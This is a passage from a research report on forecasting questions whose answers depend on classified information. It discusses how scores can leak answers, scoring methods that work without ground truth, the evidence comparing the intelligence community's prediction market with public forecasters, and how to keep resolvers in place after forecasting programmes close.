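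Computer scientists have studied the same weakness in log loss, a score based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. According to *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (2020), an adversary can choose predictions so that a single combined score matches exactly one set of answers. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) extended the attack to scores that the organiser has rounded or added noise to. In one test, 5,000 queries were enough to recover every answer. Forecasters usually can't submit thousands of sets of predictions, but a group of colleagues could compare their scores.

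A running average reveals more about individual answers than an occasional total does. If a forecaster's average is 0.200 after 39 questions and 0.215 after 40, her score on the last question was 40 × 0.215 − 39 × 0.200 = 0.80, so a forecast of about 90 percent must have been wrong. Markets reveal answers even more directly, because traders can see whether their shares paid out.

### Ways to hide the answer

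The public record doesn't show whether the ICPM ever withheld a score to protect an answer. The obvious remedies all have drawbacks:

| Remedy | What forecasters receive | How the answer may still come out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Full scores, once the answer is no longer sensitive | The organisers release the scores too early | Forecasters may wait years to learn from their mistakes |
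| Larger batches | One average for 20 or more questions | Very good and very bad averages | Forecasters can't tell which forecasts were wrong |
| Rounding | An average to one decimal place, or a grade | Some forecasts produce revealing grades | The grades hide real differences in skill |
| Closed group | Full scores for people who may read the answer | Members talk to colleagues | Most forecasters get no feedback |

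Large batches hide the answers better if the organisers accept only whole percentages. The answer to each question can then move the total score by at most 50 steps of 0.02. Nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers but no more than 451 possible totals, so some sets must share a total. With 20 questions, there are more than a million sets and at most 1,001 totals.

But a forecaster with an excellent record can still work out the answers from her average score. If she gave each of 20 questions either 90 or 10 percent and her average is 0.01, she was right every time and knows all 20 answers. If her average is 0.05, she was wrong exactly once, so she can be 95 percent sure of each answer. Feedback therefore most needs protection when it goes to good forecasters, whom the organisers would most like to encourage.

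Rounding has a similar weakness. If the organisers round the average for the four forecasts above to one decimal place, a forecaster who sees 0.1 can still work out that the 40, 30 and 10 percent questions all resolved no.

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* suggested calculating scores from a random subset of the answers, or from answers that the organiser has randomly altered. Suppose the organisers flip each answer with a probability of 20 percent before scoring. Someone who thought yes and no equally likely, and then works out that the recorded answer is yes, can be only 80 percent sure that the real answer is yes. Because the organisers chose the flip rate, they can apply the surrogate correction without having to estimate the rate. Combining the two methods is this report's inference. After the correction, a forecast of 90 percent scores −0.26 or 1.08 instead of 0.01 or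 0.81, so it takes many more questions to tell skill from luck. A security officer might also consider 80 percent certainty about a secret too much to give away.

### Scoring people against each other

Organisers could also score forecasts without using the answer at all, through methods known as peer prediction. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) summarises the intuition that truthful and informative answers help to predict the state of the world, and so also what other truthful people will answer. An organiser can therefore reward a forecaster for how well her report predicts other people's reports.

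The simplest method pays people when their answers match, but it discourages them from using knowledge that others lack. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but labels it "lynx" because her partner probably doesn't know the species. An analyst who has read a restricted report is in the same position. If the report has convinced her that the chance of a nerve agent is 80 percent, but she expects colleagues who haven't read it to say 20 percent, she has to say 20 percent to match them.

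Scoring each forecaster against the average of the others is an improvement, because a crowd's average is usually closer to the truth than one person's answer. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, does this temporarily with questions from prediction platforms. Until a question resolves, it measures the squared distance between the system's forecast and the crowd's from the previous day. This is reasonable because the crowd's forecast tends to approach the answer as the closing date nears, and the real answer eventually replaces it. If the fact stays secret permanently, the crowd's forecast may never get closer to the answer.

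Surrogate scoring can also work without a resolver. *Replication Markets* (2020) used all participants' predictions across many questions to estimate a stand-in for the truth and that stand-in's error rates. Under its assumptions, a forecaster's average score converges on the Brier score she would have received if the answers had been available. The paper compared the two scores on predictions about whether works of art would exceed a certain price. That check relied on looking up the prices, and nobody could do the same for a set of secrets.

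### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for scoring forecasts on questions that nobody can settle, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. IARPA funded part of the work. The organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Forecasters earn more the closer their predictions are to that median.

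Forecasters could in principle agree on a lazy answer. In the researchers' example, three forecasters must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all write 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, no one gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always models carefully, and expects careful modelling to lead to the same number, the others have to do it too in order to match.

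The researchers also recognised that a forecaster might ignore evidence that the other group lacked. Their remedy was large teams whose members share information freely. If each person has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that a team of 50 misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Need-to-know rules prevent such teams from forming. A team of four would miss the article 66 percent of the time, and a team with no access to a secret report would certainly miss it. Reciprocal scoring on a classified network would therefore encourage analysts to disregard secret reports that the other group hasn't seen.

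The researchers tested the method in 2021 on ten questions whose answers became public, including oil prices, the temperature in New York and the number of COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on the true outcomes, another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery that ignored accuracy. The researchers measured each person's errors relative to the control group's average, so a more negative number is better:

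| Group | Median error, best estimate only | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against real outcomes on the main measure, slightly worse on the other, and clearly better than no incentive. However, as Lehmann pointed out, the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing on the true outcomes, so participants were predicting people who had a reason to find the truth. In a classified tournament without answers, neither group would have that incentive.

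In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change the number of US deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts of the death toll itself, which anyone could check, were too low. Together they forecast 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but the country reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. The reported toll for 2020 was within the range they thought possible, and other forecasts at the time were similar, but the teams' agreement did not rule out a shared mistake.

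Afterwards, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15 percent on average.

### Self-resolving markets

A self-resolving market scores forecasts against its own final price instead of an outside answer. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes one in which forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one.

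If the previous forecast was *q*, a forecaster changes it to *p* and the final forecast is *r*, she receives

*r* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Suppose a forecaster raises the market's forecast from 20 to 50 percent. If the market ends at 70 percent, she gains 0.50. If it falls back to 20 percent, she loses 0.19.

The final forecast can stand in for the true answer because the person making it has seen everyone else's forecasts. But someone who forecasts just before her could profit by exaggerating, since she would take the exaggeration as evidence and move further in the same direction. Paying the last few people a flat fee removes that incentive. For anyone earlier, the later evidence should outweigh the exaggeration. The organisers set the closing probability according to how many forecasters they want. To score 40 people on average and pay a flat fee to the last ten,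 they should close the market with a probability of 1/50 after each forecast.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof needs several conditions:

- Forecasters are rational, care only about their average payment and start from the same beliefs.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew.
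- Once the true answer is fixed, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
- Everyone's evidence is worth something, and nobody's is conclusive.

The last two conditions are hard to meet when the evidence is secret. Analysts who have read the same report don't have independent evidence, and an analyst who has seen an authenticated photograph of the nerve agent has nearly conclusive evidence.

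The number of later forecasters also matters. The researchers gave a formula for the largest possible gap between a forecaster's own belief and what she expects the final forecast to be. By this formula, 21 later forecasters are enough to keep the gap below one percentage point if everyone's evidence points the right way 80 percent of the time, but 149 are required if it does so only 60 percent of the time. A typical question on the ICPM probably attracted fewer than 60 traders, and a question restricted to people who had read a particular report might have had four.

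The design has equilibria other than honest reporting. In one, everyone repeats the same number, but then nobody improves the forecast or earns anything, so people have a reason to prefer honesty. In another, everyone swaps the meanings of yes and no, although this seems unlikely in practice. The researchers did not test the market on people and described such tests as the most important next step.

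Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams tested a simpler version in *Self-resolving information markets* (2018). Six people traded on the share of black balls in an imaginary urn as the experimenters sent them random draws from it. In each of ten rounds, three traded in a market that paid according to the real share and three in a market that paid according to its own closing price. The markets closed at a random moment so that nobody could place a large bet just before the close to move the final price in their favor.

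The self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, against 0.033 for the ordinary ones. Nearly all of this difference came from one round in which the ordinary market closed at 72 percent and the true share was 28. Without that round, the averages were about 0.013 and 0.014. With so few markets, the experiment shows only that self-resolution can work. All participants also received the same draws, so nobody had to decide whether to use private evidence. The researchers knew of one earlier experiment on such markets, a study of risk and vulnerability, but its results were confidential for national security reasons.

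### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Peer methods reward agreement, even if the whole group is wrong. Suppose an agency has told its staff that there is a 90 percent chance that Country Z has made a nerve agent, and most of them repeat that number. A sceptic thinks the chance is 20 percent. If the organisers score her by her squared distance from the median, her penalty is 0.49 for reporting 20 percent and 0 for reporting 90 percent. If they used the true answer instead, she would expect a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20 percent and 0.65 for reporting 90 percent.

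Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams discussed this objection using John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a beauty contest in which people try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. An informed trader can ignore the crowd in an ordinary market because the outcome will prove her right, but that may never happen in a self-resolving market.

They replied that people need something obvious to coordinate on, and that the question is the only thing everyone in the market can see, so they will try to answer it. They also pointed out that share prices usually reflect how well companies are doing, although nobody ever announces a share's correct value. The comparison is imperfect, because companies eventually pay dividends or go bankrupt. And in an intelligence agency, the official estimate is at least as obvious as the question. Staff might well coordinate on that instead,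 and prices would then reflect what officials already believed.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honesty without knowing the answer. He concluded that organisations should not adopt them yet, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak and most participants can't understand how their answers affect their rewards. He also noted that a proper scoring rule still encourages honesty if there is only some chance that the organisers will use it. This suggests that a classified platform could take the simpler approach of announcing that it will score one question in ten, chosen at random, against the truth. Forecasters wouldn't know which questions counted, so they would have a reason to be honest on all of them. No published account describes an agency trying this.

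The draw must not depend on the answers, or it would create the same bias as voiding. If six of 60 questions were drawn each year, each forecaster would get only six scores, too few to identify the best people. But the organisers would have to protect only six answers, and an analyst with unusual evidence would have no reason to hide it.

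## Whether access to secret information made forecasts better

The usual summary of the record is that forecasters without access to secret reports did better than analysts who had it, although access should be an advantage. Samotin and colleagues wrote that the ICPM's forecasts were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports, and that ACE's were more accurate than the ICPM's. ACE's forecasters worked almost entirely from public information, while some of the agencies' leading experts wrote the intelligence reports.

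Two comparisons support this ranking, but in both, the groups differed in much more than their access to secrets, and researchers still disagree about what caused the gaps.

### The market against the written reports

In Stastny and Lehner's study of 99 questions, five experienced analysts judged what probabilities the intelligence reports implied. For every question, a reader gave four answers in a fixed order:

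1. her own forecast, before reading the report
2. the probability that the report implied
3. the probability that it implied in the light of events since its publication
4. her own forecast again

The researchers compared these answers with the market's price on the day the reader submitted them, usually early in the period the question was open. They published average absolute errors, and Mandel later calculated Brier scores from the same data. Lower is better on both measures.

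| Forecast | Average absolute error | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ICPM price | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.371 | 0.194 |
| Probability the reports implied | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| The same, allowing for later events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading | Not published | 0.150 |

The market beat the reports on 69 of the 99 questions, and its lead was much too large to be chance. But traders had newer information, because each question appeared on the market between 13 and 237 days after the matching report was published.

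Stastny and Lehner reasoned that the market's lead should have grown with the delay if newer information explained it. But the lead shrank, from 0.170 for delays of up to 35 days to 0.117 for 36 to 50 days and 0.017 for longer delays. They took this as evidence that the market's method was better. But a better method should have kept roughly the same lead at every delay, so the questions with long delays probably differed in some other way.

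They also compared the market with the readers' third answer, which allowed for later events. That narrowed the market's lead from 0.114 to 0.092, so recent news accounts for about a fifth of it, or more if the traders together knew things the readers didn't.

Both sets of forecasts were poorly calibrated. Four of the 15 events that the market put at around 70 percent happened, as did two of the 22 events for which the reports implied a chance of around 50 percent. The calibration index is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events occurred, so zero is perfect. It was 0.047 for the market and 0.097 for the reports, compared with 0.014 to 0.025 in earlier studies of expert forecasts.

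Access to secret information does not in itself seem to cause poor calibration. Mandel and Barnes found that strategic intelligence forecasts were very well calibrated, although the analysts tended to be underconfident.

Only 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering every question with a certain "no" would have given an average absolute error of about 0.18, far lower than the market's 0.302. This is partly because absolute error rewards exaggerated forecasts. But the same answers would also have had a Brier score of about 0.18, and a forecast of 18 percent on every question would have scored about 0.15, compared with the market's 0.188. The comparison is rough, because Mandel's average gives more weight to questions with more readers, and nobody knew beforehand how few events would happen. Still, neither the traders nor the experts seem to have given enough weight to how rarely such events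 occur.

### Mandel's objection and the reply

Mandel doubted that the readers' answers measured what the reports implied at all. The readers had written down their own forecasts just before the researchers asked what the report implied. It is hard to extract one number from a long document, and their own forecast was an easy substitute. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.52. Readers who forecast well themselves also found more accurate forecasts in the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers.

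The second correlation is less damaging than it looks because the readers answered different sets of questions, and one who got harder questions would have scored badly on both. But readers' average Brier scores for their own forecasts ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the choice of readers could have greatly changed how accurate the reports appeared.

Mandel also found that the readers' own forecasts, made alone and before they read the reports, were about as good as the market's, at 0.194 against 0.188. This weakens the idea that the market won because it combined many people's opinions. The study was too small to establish a tie, though, and his statistics are consistent with anything from a 0.04 lead for the market to a 0.03 lead for the readers. The market also had the lower absolute error, by 0.07, probably because most answers were no and its prices were often low.

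He listed other differences between traders and authors. Traders chose their questions, decided when to forecast and update, and learned how accurate they had been. They were volunteers, who probably liked working with numbers. Authors usually have an assigned topic, a deadline and managers who hold them responsible for the result. Any of these differences could have affected accuracy, even if both groups had read the same classified information.

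Lehner and Stastny replied that a high correlation does not prove bias. Someone who guesses Toronto's average temperature for each month and then copies a weather website's forecasts will get two lists that rise and fall together, because both describe the same months. To allow for this, they compared each reader's interpretations with other readers' own forecasts, which could not have influenced those interpretations. That correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.43 when both answers came from the same reader. They concluded that personal opinion explained roughly 12 percent of the variation in the interpretations, the difference between the squares of the two correlations.

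They also said that they had measured the reports as readers understood them, and had never tried to find the probabilities the reports' writers had in mind. If readers misread a report, that is one reason its forecasts perform badly in practice. This is a good answer for a manager who wants to know what policymakers will take from a report. It doesn't help establish whether the writers knew more than the market, since nobody asked them for their probabilities. The reply also doesn't address the readers' near-tie with the market.

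### What the reports added to the readers' forecasts

Stastny and Lehner compared each reader's forecasts on the same question before and after reading a restricted report, which is the closest thing in the public record to a test of what secret material adds. They found that 113 forecasts became more accurate and 91 became less accurate, a difference that could easily be chance.

When readers moved towards the report's forecast, 72 forecasts improved and 81 got worse, which is no better than chance. When they moved away from it, 32 of 37 forecasts improved. One reader started at 60 percent, judged that the report implied 75 percent, and finished at 25 percent. The researchers inferred that people could learn from a report's explanation of events while rejecting its conclusion.

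News may also explain some of the improvement. Just before readers gave their final forecasts, the researchers asked them to consider events since publication, and 179 of 188 changes were in the direction those events suggested.

In Mandel's figures the gain was much larger, with the average Brier score improving from 0.194 before reading to 0.150 afterwards. That was also better than the market, by a margin that would arise by chance about one time in 11. But the published standard deviation of the scores after reading, 0.355, is suspiciously high. Brier scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.150 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.357, and they reach that only if every forecast is completely certain. The same people's scores before reading had a standard deviation of 0.238, so they had not been forecasting with complete certainty. An error in the data or the calculation seems more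 likely, though this is an inference and neither side mentioned it.

### The market against the Good Judgment Project

An unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who later managed HFC, and three colleagues compared the ICPM with the Good Judgment Project. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who both worked for Good Judgment Inc., summarised the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The comparison covered 139 of the 161 questions from ACE's third year, which ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, but Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler did not know which 139.

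Goldstein's team tried about 20 ways of combining the project's forecasts. The best, All Surveys Logit, used only the polls. It took the latest forecasts from selected participants and gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and a promising psychological profile. Then it moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent, a step known as extremising. This is done because several people who each have a different reason for saying 70 percent have stronger evidence together than any of them has alone. One common method, squaring the odds, would turn 70 percent into 84 percent.

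The ICPM's score was 0.23 and that of All Surveys Logit was 0.15, which is 34.7 percent lower. In a review of the evidence, technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, gave the results for two simpler methods as well. (Arb is a research consultancy, and the other two names are forum usernames.)

| Good Judgment forecasts | Accuracy compared with the ICPM |
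|---|---|
| All Surveys Logit | Error 34.7% lower |
| The project's own prediction market | About the same |
| Plain average of forecasters | Notably worse |

Comparing the two markets is the most useful way to judge the value of secret access, because both combined forecasts in a similar way and only the ICPM's traders could read classified reports. Those traders did no better than the members of the public trading in the Good Judgment market. Either the classified reports added little on these questions, or the Good Judgment traders had some other advantage that made up for not having them.

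Picking the best of many methods after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its lead. Goldstein and his colleagues answered that several other methods had come within 2 percent of the best one.

The measure may have favoured the polls too. Goldstein's team averaged each question's Brier score over the days it was open, and others have pointed out that this is not a proper scoring rule if a question can close early. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening on the first day, and if it doesn't, the question stays open for nine more days and resolves no. The first day's forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only a tenth of it otherwise. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10 percent would therefore get the best expected score by saying 53 percent. The project rewarded its poll participants on this measure, so they had a reason to forecast high, while the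 ICPM's traders earned points under a different rule. Real questions would seldom create such a strong incentive.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler said that the Good Judgment Project was 35 to 72 percent more accurate than its four rival teams in ACE. If they calculated all the percentages the same way, the ICPM was about as accurate as the best of those four teams.

### People or method

technicalities and colleagues argued that the method of combining forecasts caused part of the 34.7 percent gap, and put their confidence at 85 percent. They expected the same algorithm to improve the analysts' forecasts considerably, but the analysts had traded in a market, so there was no poll to test it on. Another study they reviewed, which did not involve secret information, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts and found that the forecasters led by only about 3 percent.

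In a comment on the review, Tim Oliver objected that nobody had separated the method's effect from other possible causes. Goldstein's paper had suggested several, including payment. Good Judgment participants received gift cards worth $150 for a year's work.

Results from ACE's fourth year suggest that the choice of forecasters also matters. That year the project had a market reserved for superforecasters, which was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from All Surveys Logit. Atanasov and colleagues also found that markets and polls tied that year. A market can therefore match an elaborate algorithm if its traders are good enough. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advised organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, score them on at least 100 questions and keep the top 2 percent. The ICPM had enough users to do this, but no published account says that it did.

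Secret information can also make a forecast worse. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, pointed to experiments on the "secrecy heuristic", people's tendency to give information more weight because it is secret. Suppose the chance of a coup is 20 percent, and an informant who is only slightly reliable says that one is coming. The report should raise the estimate to 27 percent. If the classification markings impress an analyst into saying 50 percent, the expected Brier score is 0.25, compared with about 0.20 for a colleague who ignores the report and stays at 20 percent (lower scores are better).

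Ruhl also questioned whether the ICPM's price represented expert opinion. An analyst who specialises in East African politics could trade on questions about the Russian currency as a break from work, without having read anything secret about it.

### How the 30 percent claim spread

On 1 November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing a participant in the project, wrote that top forecasters from outside government had done "about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts" who had access to secret data. Ruhl said that someone had leaked the results and that the intelligence community never denied the claim.

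Ignatius can't have relied on Goldstein's full data, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler. They suggested that he might have seen the previous year's results, but did not know. His wording also compared the best outsiders with the average analyst, and the best people in almost any large group will beat the average member of another.

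NPR repeated the figure, and other writers simplified it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) described a group of superforecasters as "30% better than professional CIA analysts working off classified information", although the ICPM was open to staff from many agencies. A 2017 journal article by members of the Good Judgment Project said that superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts by roughly 30 percent, citing Goldstein's paper.

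AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a more careful version. It quotes a member of the project as saying that the project had outperformed the intelligence community's market by 25 or 30 percent, about the same margin by which superforecasters were beating the project's own market. That fits the finding that the two markets were about equally accurate.

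The dispute peaked in March 2022, when Arb's review first repeated the claim about superforecasters. Oliver pointed out that All Surveys Logit had used thousands of ordinary participants and only a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment Inc. confirmed that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters, and the reviewers changed their text. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler later acknowledged that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. Their admission is credible because the company sells superforecasters' predictions and had benefited from the stronger claim.

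### A forecaster who used both systems

According to NonProphets' *Ep. 69* (2019), Koehler led the Good Judgment superforecaster market and Hypermind, a public prediction market, while he was the ICPM's top forecaster. The superforecaster market began in ACE's fourth year, so this was after the period Goldstein studied.

In the interview he discussed forecasting with open sources and with classified information, but the programme notes list only the topic. In their post, he and Urtubey De Césaris wrote that the company had no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

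His results suggest that forecasting skill carries over from one system to the other. They are weaker evidence on the value of secret information, because the same person was trading on all three markets. He would have needed a clearance to use the ICPM, and what he read there could have informed his trades on the public sites.

### What public outcomes can't show

All 139 shared questions were about events that would become public. Many such events, like elections and treaty signings, leave public evidence beforehand, so a capable outsider with time to read the news may know nearly everything relevant to the forecast. Goldstein's questions were not designed to test cases where little of the evidence is public.

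Averages can also hide a large advantage on a few questions. Suppose public evidence puts the chance of an event at 30 percent, and secret evidence raises it to 75 percent in a quarter of cases and lowers it to 15 percent in the rest. The expected Brier score is 0.210 with only the public evidence and 0.143 with the secret evidence, which is about a third lower and therefore better. But if such evidence exists for only one question in ten, the average improvement is less than 0.007. Single-question scores vary so widely that an average over 139 questions could easily be off by 0.017, so the comparison would probably miss the advantage.

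Organisers could test the value of secrets more directly by choosing questions for which secret evidence exists and randomly selecting which cleared analysts may read it. Mandel proposed giving the same questions to the ICPM and to analysts using conventional methods, but randomising access to the evidence is this report's suggestion. In the example above, the test would need about 70 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only one question in ten had secret evidence, it would need almost 7,000.

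Those calculations depend on someone eventually learning the right answers. If the outcomes stay secret, the resolver may have to rely on the same reports that the cleared analysts read. Analysts who share the resolver's mistake would then get excellent scores, as with the factory in Country Z that analysts mistook for a laboratory.

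## Keeping a resolver in place until the question closes

A cleared resolver can settle a question about a secret only while she has access to the evidence. If the question closes in three years, she may have changed jobs by then, her office may have shut, or her managers may not want anyone to know the answer.

This matters much less for public events. If a forecasting website closes a month before an election, anyone can look up the result and score the forecasts later. But when the question is whether Country Z's laboratory has made its nerve agent, there may be nobody left who is allowed to resolve it.

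### How the ICPM lost its owner

IARPA develops new methods and relies on other agencies, known as transition partners, to put them into regular use. According to Samotin and colleagues, the National Intelligence Council first took on this role for the ICPM, then handed management back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside a research agency's mandate, and the funding expired in 2020. Part of this account comes from a single anonymous interviewee, and the account does not explain why the council withdrew.

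Published accounts also do not explain what happened to questions that were still open or who kept the records. The closure was easy to miss. In June 2022, Ciocca and colleagues listed past forecasting programmes with their start and end years but gave no end year for the ICPM. Horowitz co-wrote both papers.

Officials call the gap between a working prototype and regular use the "valley of death". Ciocca and her co-authors blamed it for the end of several forecasting programmes. They also blamed the lack of a particular intended user in some programmes, and the fact that officials find it harder to see the benefit of better forecasts than of a new aircraft.

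IARPA's research programmes were short by design. The list gives start and end years for eight of them. The shortest, a prize contest, began and ended in 2018, the longest lasted six years, and the median was four. In a four-year programme, organisers would have to post a three-year question in the first year for it to close before the programme ended.

### Why few analysts used the market

The ICPM would have been harder to close if more people had depended on it. One interviewee estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited it, which would mean at most one report for every 9,500 forecasts. No interviewee knew of any attempt to use the results of ACE's prediction polls in a finished report.

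Samotin and her co-authors sorted the 25 interviewees' answers into five obstacles, and one answer could count towards several:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not find numerical probabilities useful |
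| Doubt or ignorance about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and their readers did not know the platforms' record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try a new system |
| Opaque methods | 8% | People distrusted a number they could not trace |

One interviewee explained the first obstacle by saying that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". Another suspected that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. That fear could also affect a resolver, who may have to announce that her own managers were wrong.

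One interviewee argued that most major foreign policy choices do not depend on whether the chance of an event is 20 or 40 percent. Many interviewees thought a senior "champion", preferably one who controlled a budget, could overcome this indifference. But a champion can also leave before a three-year question closes.

Sixty percent favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents expected analysts to treat the rule as a formality.

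These percentages are weak evidence of why the ICPM closed. They come mainly from answers to a question about how to turn new forecasting initiatives into permanent programmes, and the researchers counted an answer towards an obstacle if any one of them thought it was related. The gaps between the top three obstacles could easily be chance, but the gap between those three and the other two is too large to be chance. All the interviewees already knew about the platforms, so ignorance of them may have been more common than 48 percent suggests.

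### The Policy Analysis Market

DARPA cancelled the Policy Analysis Market in 2003 because of a day of political outrage. Trading had not begun, so no forecaster was left waiting for an answer. The ICPM, by contrast, ran for a decade and ended for lack of an owner.

If the outrage had come a year later, hundreds of questions might have been open, with no time to find another agency to settle them. Organisers therefore need to plan the handover before a question opens.

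### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government launched a crowd forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, the year the ICPM's funding expired. According to INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme that worked with Cosmic Bazaar, the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment ran the platform to make British intelligence analysis more rigorous.

By April 2021 about 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. The total reached 19,000 forecasts by November, and by February 2023 there were 2,000 forecasters. The operation was still smaller than the ICPM, with about 1,000 forecasts a month in its first year and a half compared with roughly 2,000 a month on the ICPM.

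Participants were anonymous volunteers who entered probabilities instead of trading. The platform ranked them by accuracy but gave no material prizes. Ciocca and her co-authors classed the platform as "open source" rather than classified, although only officials could take part. An unclassified website would also explain how allies could join so easily.

Nobody seems to have published who decides the answers on Cosmic Bazaar or what evidence they may use. The sample questions in The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) were whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date, how far Arctic sea ice would shrink and how far Covid rates would fall. News reports and official statistics could settle all three, even if the platform shut down before the questions closed.

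Cosmic Bazaar's present status is unclear. In an August notice, the Cabinet Office (2024), the department that supports the prime minister, invited suppliers to offer an off-the-shelf crowd forecasting platform for "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The notice did not name Cosmic Bazaar, so the government may have been replacing the platform, renewing its software contract or planning something separate. In any case, the government still wanted crowd forecasts more than four years after Cosmic Bazaar's launch.

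### What the US government runs now

No public source identifies a crowd forecasting platform that US intelligence agencies now run, though one could exist on a classified network. The last clear plan for one dates from autumn 2021, when Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announced that the National Intelligence Council would launch a new forecasting capability in 2022.

INFER, short for Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk, was to have three platforms. The first, a public website, opened in February 2022. It grew out of Foretell, a forecasting site at Georgetown University. The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran it with the software company Cultivate Labs, using seed money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The other two, for civilian agencies, the Defense Department and the intelligence community,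 were due later that year.

In February 2024 the research organisation RAND took over INFER's public site and renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND (2024) wrote that INFER had aimed to add classified government sites "in the future", but these do not seem to have opened.

IARPA's work is therefore indirectly connected to RAND's. IARPA's programmes supplied much of the evidence that crowds could forecast well, and the council's announcement drew on that evidence, but the platform came from a university. RAND's forecasters were its own analysts and members of the public.

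In May 2025, RAND still aimed to make the initiative the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025). That autumn it held a student tournament with the forecasting website Metaculus, and the prizes included a year among RAND's professional forecasters. By August 2026 RAND had shut down the initiative's platform, before any winner could have completed that year.

RAND left a read-only archive online with the accuracy rankings and, for each of the 298 scored questions, the answer and the history of the crowd's forecast. The programme published 409 questions, so 111 (27 percent) have no score. Some may still have been open when the platform closed, and the organisers may have voided others, but RAND did not give a breakdown.

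RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning. Analysts could adopt forecasting techniques without a permanent platform, but someone would still have to resolve the questions.

Ciocca and her co-authors asked their interviewees how likely the US government was to adopt a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years. The average answer was 74 percent. The five-year mark is about now, but the question has no definition of "adopt", no exact closing date and no resolver. Readers might disagree about whether INFER's public site counts as adoption.

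### Naming a successor

No published account describes a succession rule for the ICPM's administrators, so the provisions below are inferences from how these programmes ended. An agency might ask in January 2027 whether Country Z's laboratory will have made ten kilograms of nerve agent by 31 December 2029.

The organisers should name a post as the resolver instead of a person. If an official has a 30 percent chance of leaving her job each year, she has a 34 percent chance (0.7³) of still being there after three years. By then the post will usually have a new holder, who should get the same access as part of the job.

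But the whole office may close, so a second office should also be ready to take over the question. If each office has a 15 percent chance of closing in any year, one office has a 61 percent chance of surviving three years. The chance that at least one of two offices survives is 85 percent if their closures are independent. Two offices in the same agency could disappear in one reorganisation, so the second should have a different budget and different managers. It must also be able to get clearance for the same evidence, which may be impossible for the most sensitive sources.

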